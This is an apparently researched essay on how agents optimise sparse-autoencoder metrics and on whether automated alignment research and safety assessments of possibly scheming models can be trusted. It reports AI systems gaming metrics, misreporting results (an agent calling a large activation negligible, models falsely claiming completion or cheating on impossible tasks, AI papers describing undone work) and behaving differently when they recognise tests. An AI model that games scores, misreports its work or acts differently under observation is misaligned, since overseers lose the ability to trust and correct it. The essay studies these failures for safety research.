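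| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' latents | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

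The top three agents' scores are too close to rank, since Kimi's overall score had a standard deviation of 1.87 across three runs. All the agents were fairly good at finding latents that respond to the right text and much worse at finding latents that steer the model.

The steering gap is better evidence that activations are a poor guide to steering than that the agents are weak at causal research. Tan and colleagues draw the second conclusion, but the agents saw only activations while they searched and had no way to steer the model, while some of the experts' latents came from public steering presets. The benchmark also set the steering strength by different rules for the agents and the experts. Wang and colleagues had found that autointerp scores are a poor guide to steering too.

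The search records give more direct evidence about the agents, and some of the work was good. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that was strongly active on sentences about cats. It then wrote two test phrases, "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The latent was active on both, so Claude concluded that it detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote sensible comparisons and then ignored them, submitting a latent that activated more strongly on the English translation (4.50) than on the Portuguese sentence (3.81). For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a latent with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and called this activation negligible in its report. Running more experiments did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts per task and scored lower than Kimi K3, which wrote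 about 39.

SAEScientist-Bench would be a risky target for agents to optimise. GPT-5.6 Sol's latent for Portuguese separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' latent, at 88.8 against 85.0. But other latents were more strongly active on Portuguese text, so its rank score was 3.97, which brought its overall score down to 64.2, against 95.0 for the experts' latent. An agent optimising the overall score would discard this latent. The steering score also doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense. In a task on property listings, Kimi K3 chose a latent that steered more strongly than the alternative, but 52.5% of its outputs degenerated, compared with 32.5% for the alternative.

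The benchmark compares latents with other latents, so it can't show that an SAE was the right tool. For example, a one-line prompt would presumably also make Gemma answer in Portuguese, without an SAE.

### From SHIFT to SCR and TPP

Sam Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human Interpretable Feature Trimming) in 2024 as a way for a person to repair a biased classifier. It starts from the same classifier as SCR, one trained only on male professors and female nurses. A person reads what each of the most influential latents responds to, decides whether it is relevant to profession, and sets the irrelevant ones to zero.

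No training data isolate gender, so the person has to understand the latents. The task therefore tests something an SAE is supposed to offer and a linear probe does not.

A human judge is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each latent, Claude saw the five passages that activated it most and the five words it most promoted, and rated its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The team labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt where Claude disagreed. They measured the remaining agreement with Cohen's kappa:

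κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of cases. Both kappas may be too high if the team measured them on the same examples it used to adjust the prompt.

They also made a version with no judge at all. It trains a second classifier to predict gender directly, then removes the latents that most affect that classifier. A latent's effect is

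effect = (d · P)(ā_pos − ā_neg)

where d is the latent's direction, P is the classifier's weights, and the last bracket is the latent's average activity on texts with the attribute minus its average on texts without it. SAEBench's SCR works this way. TPP goes further and drops the biased classifier.

With stored activations, this version takes seconds to compute, and Karvonen and colleagues recommended its scores for monitoring SAEs during training. But it needs gender labels, and a person who has those doesn't need SHIFT, because they could balance the training data or remove gender with an established method. Marks and colleagues had used the same selection rule only as an upper limit, to show how well SHIFT could work if somebody already knew which latents to remove. The automated score also doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the latents. It uses the same data and the same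 formula for success as the original task, but it doesn't test whether someone can pick out the gender latents without labels, which is the ability that made the task worth doing.

Automating SHIFT also added a setting, because SCR removes a fixed number of latents, whereas a person using SHIFT removes however many look irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues increased that number until the SAEs' scores differed significantly, and said the best choice was an open problem. But better SAEs need not score higher at that setting, as SCR's low ranking of the perfect SAE showed.

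The team checked the new scores and found that results with and without Claude's judgement correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. Scores also rose during training, and newer designs beat the original one, as expected. But these checks compared very different designs over only about 200 million tokens of training. The later audit trained SAEs for 1.5 billion tokens and found that some scores fell. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, which an optimiser could exploit.

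Marks co-wrote the paper, so the problem was not ignorance of the original task. The paper also warned that the scores should serve only as additional evidence within a broader set of evaluations. An agent told to maximise one of these scores would have no reason to follow that advice.

### Objections to judging by tasks

The DeepMind team accepts that a task is still a proxy and subject to Goodhart's law. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such confessions and miss every model that lies without writing this. With tasks, unlike with reconstruction error, a baseline can reveal an empty success, and researchers can add another task with different data when they suspect a quirk. Tasks are therefore better evidence, but they are still not safe to optimise indefinitely, as Chen and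 colleagues' agents showed when they had only one benchmark.

Tasks also take more time. If a person needs a minute to judge a latent and SHIFT requires judging 50, each SAE takes 50 minutes. An agent can train about 72 SAEs a day on SynthSAEBench, and judging them all would take 60 hours. It is more practical to let the agent search with a fast score and use the slower task only on the few best candidates. The fast score then only has to be good enough to get real improvements into that group, not to rank every SAE correctly.

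A harder objection is that tasks favour supervised methods. Anyone who can write a benchmark for a concept usually has labelled examples of it, and a linear probe trained on them is hard to beat. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and now recommends SAEs mainly for discovery. The remedy is to choose tasks for which nobody has labels, such as finding a hidden goal or SHIFT with its human judge. The baselines must then work without labels too. For a hidden goal, they might be agents that only talk to the model, or agents that search its training data.

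Some researchers think focusing on tasks will draw the field away from understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability requires extra resources and must compete with methods that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it explains anything. It says measures of understanding and usefulness are supposed to coexist, but in practice "the metric one eats the other". The essay counts natural language autoencoders as failures on both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. A reader of the DeepMind post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

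The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. It also argues that a task can measure understanding directly. Someone with a theory of how a model works can use it to predict what the model will do in a new situation, then check the prediction. This is less helpful to someone who is still looking for a theory.

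The objection seems partly right for agents. A loop that keeps only higher scores discards puzzling results, and some of those are more valuable than a higher score. In Chanin's run, for example, extra corrections to the encoder improved reconstruction but made the latents worse, and a person noticed this and tried to explain it. Agents can search for higher scores while people decide which puzzling results to pursue, and people should probably keep that decision for now.

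### An admission test for one metric

The following procedure combines checks from the studies above. It is not an established standard, and the pass marks are judgements. The least demanding steps come first, so that a bad metric fails before anyone puts much work into it. Sae-probes, the most reliable score in Chanin's audit, is a good example because published figures already cover the early steps.

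Researchers should **measure the metric's noise** by evaluating one SAE five times with different random seeds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* turned off stored activations for this step so that the runs shared nothing. For sae-probes with five latents, the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. With only five runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The metric passes if the improvements researchers care about are clearly larger than the noise.

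**The metric should be tested on SAEs of known quality.** A random SAE should score much worse than a trained one. On sae-probes the gap was 0.136, or about 17 steps of 0.008. An SAE with a shuffled decoder should also score much worse, but sae-probes can't detect the shuffle, so it fails this test on its own. An agent could still use sae-probes alongside a second score that depends on the decoder, such as RAVEL, if any change that lowers the second score is rejected.

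*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) offers another possible guard. It proves an upper limit on a language model's prediction loss, using a version of the model that runs on SAE reconstructions. A shuffled decoder would ruin those reconstructions and raise the limit. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that the limit does not show whether people can understand the latents.

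On synthetic data, a metric should rank a perfect SAE first or nearly first when compared with trained SAEs. SCR fails this test. The synthetic version of sparse probing should pass it on single features, because one latent of a perfect SAE gives the right answer by itself. But trained SAEs also score near the maximum on single features, so an agent should work on combinations of features.

SAE probes should be compared with a supervised baseline, logistic regression on the same activations, with access to the same tokens and labels. Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison and found that SAE probes added nothing on average. An agent that raises the sae-probes score may therefore claim a better SAE, but it may claim a better way to detect concepts only if its probes also beat the regression.

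Researchers could run a short search in which one agent optimises the synthetic version of the metric for a day. They would then train the three best candidates on a language model, with several seeds and several levels of L0, and compare them with the unmodified design on a task the agent did not optimise. If each candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 14%. Testing each at the 1.7% significance level brings that chance back to about 5%.

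This step will often be inconclusive. With three seeds per version at one level of L0, a candidate passes only if it beats the original by about 2.6 times the standard deviation between seeds. If none of the three candidates passes, the results don't justify a longer search with this metric.

**Before the search starts, researchers should set aside one task with data from a new source** and use it only once, on the final winner. A random subset of the benchmark would not be enough, because Wen and colleagues found that hidden questions with the same patterns as the visible ones did not expose shortcuts. SHIFT with a real person would suit an SAE metric well because it restores the human judgement that SCR left out. At a minute per latent, judging the winner and the original design would take under two hours.

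The costs below are rough estimates based on an assumed rental price of $5 an hour for a graphics card. The estimates include 110 minutes for each evaluation on a language model, the time the original eight-part suite by Karvonen and colleagues takes on a small SAE, and two and a half hours of set-up for each reseed. Sae-probes was added to the suite later and may take longer.

| Step | Work | Estimated cost |
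|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5 evaluations with fresh set-up, 22 hours | $110 |
| Random and shuffled SAEs | 2 evaluations, 4 hours | $20 |
| Perfect SAE | 35 synthetic SAEs for comparison, 12 hours | $60 |
| Supervised baseline | Logistic regression on the same activations | Small |
| Short search | One agent for 24 hours | $540 |
| Transfer | 3 candidates on a language model | At least $3,000 |
| Unused test | 1 winner and the original design | Mostly staff time |

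The search figure is based on Wen and colleagues' spending of $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or about $22 an hour. The transfer figure is based on Chanin's estimate that testing one change properly costs more than $1,000. The total is a little under $4,000 before staff time, about a fifth of what Wen and colleagues spent on their search. Four-fifths of the total is for transfer, and SCR would have failed after less than $200 had been spent.

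## Does the lesson hold for alignment research that has no score?

Researchers can test a metric before agents optimise it, but some of the most important alignment work has no metric. Before a company releases a powerful model, somebody has to decide whether the evidence shows it is safe, and no program can quickly grade that decision. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that agents doing this work could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

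### Work that people check badly

Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain of models in which each generation of agents helps people research how to align the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the model, which then helps assess its successor. A wrong assessment could therefore let a scheming model help assess the next one.

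Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts agree on the answer to a crisp task, such as checking a proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but people may still judge it well. For example, nearly everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though few could define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those they call hard to supervise, where the criteria are unclear and human judgement is also systematically flawed. These include deciding what a test result implies about a model's real alignment, combining many pieces of evidence, and choosing which research directions to pursue. SAE researchers made the first kind of mistake, misjudging what a result implies, when they treated lower reconstruction error as progress towards understanding.

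Errors in alignment research that has no score can survive review because agents learn from the same human judgement that later checks their work. If people reward research that looks right, agents learn to produce it, and the errors that remain are mostly ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Errors can also survive because agents can write far more than people can read carefully.

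Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these cases because they knew that any reported success had to be false. They would not have that knowledge when judging a safety assessment.

Human research has undetected errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. They corrected the error because they kept testing their ideas with new experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the first clear evidence against an optimistic assessment might be the behaviour of a misaligned model that is already in use. This argument applies mainly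 to future models powerful enough to do irreversible harm, whereas the mistakes about SAEs mostly wasted researchers' time.

### How sound papers add up to a wrong assessment

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it isn't. But each paper has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption, in which case its result is equally likely either way.

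If the ten papers rest on ten unrelated assumptions, each one multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and together they reduce the probability from 20% to 0.06%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, together they multiply the odds by 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.10, and the probability falls only to 2.5%. Someone who mistook the second case for the first would underestimate the risk about fortyfold. Even an unlimited number of papers resting on that same assumption could not bring the probability below 2.4%.

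These numbers are invented, but SAE research had the same structure in 2024. Papers on new designs reported real reductions in reconstruction error, on the assumption that these made SAEs more useful. Another paper of that kind could not have tested that assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make the problem worse, because copies of a model share weights, training data and whatever biases their training rewarded. Some shared assumptions are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others are not. An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but then the assessment depends on the agent's choice.

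### Two ways to train better judgement

Training agents directly on human grades won't fix this, because the grades are unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives, but neither is ready.

The first is to train agents on a related task that people can grade, and rely on the training generalising to the task they can't. Developers might want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it learns what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict bad tests. And to check whether the skill carried over, developers would have to judge the new experiments, which they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way to judge the harder task.

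The second alternative, scalable oversight, aims to improve judgement by using AI to help people check work they could not check alone. In debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until the dispute comes down to one step that a person can judge. This works best when the claim follows from its steps, as in a proof. A safety assessment also depends on steps such as estimating how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about those. Even if people judge every step correctly, someone has to combine the resulting probabilities, and there is no good existing method for doing so when steps share an assumption.

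Both alternatives can be tested experimentally. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't, then measuring how much a method helps the laypeople. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with the help of agents. Such tests have known answers, so they can show that an oversight method fails. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works, since it might not extend to questions that no expert can answer.

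### Is the answer to build more scores?

Wen and colleagues, whose agents far outperformed the human baseline on weak-to-strong supervision, are more hopeful. They conclude that agents can already automate research whose results a computer can grade. They think the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. They also hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let people train models on work that people can't grade.

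The two groups disagree less than it may seem, because deciding whether an evaluation measures what matters is one of Bowkis and colleagues' hard-to-supervise tasks. If Wen and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, automation will speed up everything except this decision, which people make badly, and each choice of metric will direct far more work. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents will eventually design metrics too, and that a flawed metric would then affect all the research that optimises for it.

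Researchers still disagree about how much of alignment research can get a trustworthy score. Chanin's audit showed that the record for SAEs is discouraging. The record is better for bad behaviour such as giving in to jailbreaks, for which researchers already had several usable benchmarks.

In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating research by its output and evaluating it by the process that produced it. A reader judging a string theory textbook can work through its claims, or can consider its authors' reputation and whether it was peer reviewed. Most real judgements combine the two. For example, a detailed, consistent alibi is evidence of innocence because few people could invent one, but it would mean little coming from a superintelligence that could do so easily.

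A human reviewer usually has good reason to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. The reviewer has less reason to think this of an agent, and so has to check its output more strictly. Carlsmith suggests two ways to learn more about the process behind the output. Researchers can study how agents' behaviour generalises from easy tasks to harder ones that people can still grade, and they can look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Interpretability is meant to provide the second kind of evidence, so a bad interpretability metric could weaken the checks on other automated research.

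Wen and colleagues could still check their agents' outputs directly. They understood the agents' ideas and verified them in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. But they expect the ideas to become harder to understand if agents are rewarded only for results, and warn that science would then be "merely hill-climbing". To prevent this, they propose training agents to make their work easy to follow.

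Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can check it. In some work, they only need to see whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they judge experiments and interpretations, and new data can prove their judgments wrong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI that matches the best human alignment researchers will depend mostly on experiments. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight. For instance, they could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data and test whether physicists from other fields can reach the right answers with the model's help.

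SAE research is normal science by this definition, yet its evaluation went wrong for more than a year. Experiments eventually corrected it, which supports Carlsmith's optimism, but such a slow correction might come too late for a safety assessment. Carlsmith accepts that the case for trusting an automated researcher would be partly conceptual. A reader of the essay also worried that companies can ultimately check progress in AI capabilities against measures such as revenue, while people can check progress in alignment only by their own judgement. Capabilities research might therefore be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

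### How well do models judge research?

Agents that choose research directions need to recognise good proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. In the benchmark, a model has to pick which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

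The researchers themselves found this hard. Before the discussions, they agreed with colleagues outside their pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards they agreed 68% of the time, but only on judgements they were highly confident in. Misreadings explained 17% of the disagreements, and different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise explained 23%. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human accuracy at 77%. The benchmark therefore covers the clearest cases, and people would do worse on ordinary ones.

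Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the best of 19 models, and all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. As with SAEs, the best of many can score well by luck. The score of a model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also average about 60%. Fable's result is probably not all luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and a similar improvement appeared when it scored proposals one at a time. But all these results come from the same few pairs.

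Part of the gap may be easy to close. Fable scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they had been warned against this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

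On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One of the study's authors agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both objections weaken the comparison with people, but they don't show that current models are good judges. Baig and colleagues caution that, with so few pairs of proposals, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which models judge best.

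Models do much better when their choices lead to a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tests differ in more than scoring, since the models in TasteVal could learn from each experiment, while those in TASTE had to judge a written plan. Still, choosing an experiment to raise a known score seems to be a different skill from judging which question is worth asking.

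Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse. Its agents, working from research published up to 2025, proposed broad directions similar to those that people pursued in 2026 but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, that benchmark rewards resemblance to what people later published, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against an agent.

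Judging finished work may be easier than judging proposals, but the evidence can mislead. In a Harvard study covered in Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred AI reviews to human ones in 87% of their comparisons. That measures how good a review looks to an editor, not whether it finds the errors in a paper, and Bowkis and colleagues worry that the two can differ.

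Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had nine AI systems write 135 papers on open scientific problems, according to Inc. Russia. The AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, found that 114 of them failed a check on scientific integrity, most often because they described work the system had not done. Scientists agreed with the judge about scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine systems that wrote papers and had the most papers without violations, so its ranking needs an independent check.

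### Where the comparison with SAEs holds

The history of SAE metrics is most relevant where people choose research questions because a convenient score exists. In 2024 researchers worked on reconstruction error partly because anyone could compute it, and spent less effort finding out whether SAEs were useful. Automating research adds to this pressure because an automated research loop can't run without a score. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that already had benchmarks, which was sensible for a first study. If laboratories keep assigning agents to problems where they can show progress, work on problems without benchmarks may fall behind even though nobody has decided that it matters less.

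The comparison also holds where there is no ground truth. Researchers have no list of the concepts a language model really uses or of its real goals. In both cases they build artificial examples with known answers, such as SynthSAEBench or a model with a planted goal, but they can't be sure that real models resemble them.

The lesson is weaker where people can observe the behaviour they care about. They can usually tell from a model's answer whether it helped with a harmful request, but it is harder to tell whether a latent represents a concept. The gains in Chen and colleagues' main runs carried over to hidden benchmarks for all ten failures, whereas gains in SAE scores rarely carried over in this way. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour changed when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. Even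 a behavioural test is therefore partly a proxy when the concern is deception or scheming.

Some of the SAE failures were also much easier to prevent than the ones Bowkis and colleagues describe. An agent can quickly compare an SAE probe with logistic regression if asked, so automation should make missing baselines rarer.

A safety assessment has no standard baseline of this kind, but it could have a control. Heap and colleagues exposed a weakness in SAE scores by computing them on language models with random weights. Researchers could similarly run the entire assessment on a model deliberately trained to scheme. If the result were just as reassuring, the assessment would be worthless. If the assessment detected the scheming, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because scheming that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

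### Would a fleet of agents have noticed?

People found the problems with SAEs because separate teams tried to use them for different jobs, such as probing, steering and detecting harmful requests. The teams' methods had different weaknesses, so they were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The researchers also published results that many of them had not wanted. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would outperform other methods, the DeepMind team included the developer of the Gated SAE, and Chanin found fault with a benchmark he had helped build. Publishing the results let other researchers check the evidence and argue about it, as Marks did.

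Many copies of one model would lack much of this variety. Wen and colleagues' agents soon settled on a few kinds of idea unless each started with a different suggestion. Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance did not help, because that list was lopsided too.

Similar reviewers are a problem for the same reason. Ten reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together miss about one error in a thousand if their misses were independent, but they would still miss half if they all missed the same ones.

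Agents do have one advantage over people because they can record every failed experiment. Researchers tend to publish successes, so others waste time repeating failures they never heard about. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents' logs keep every negative result and dead end by default. A complete record might have shown earlier that SAEs kept losing to simple methods, if somebody had asked the agents to try those methods.

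Agents can also notice that a metric is bad, as Arcadia's did in two runs. But they built harder tests only in the run where they could no longer raise the score. In the other, an agent could still gain from the flaw and exploited it. Spotting a flaw is therefore not enough, and a fleet may also need agents whose task is to refute the others' results and whose reward doesn't depend on the shared score. Using models from different developers would probably make them less likely to miss the same flaws, although they may still share training data and methods.

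Researchers could test such a fleet on a problem that people have already solved. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data end, so that the model can't remember the answer. Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench would suit models whose training data end before then. The agents would get the benchmark and instructions to improve SAEs, with no hint that any of its metrics were faulty. Researchers would then check whether any agent reported that SCR ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones, or whether they all just raised the score.
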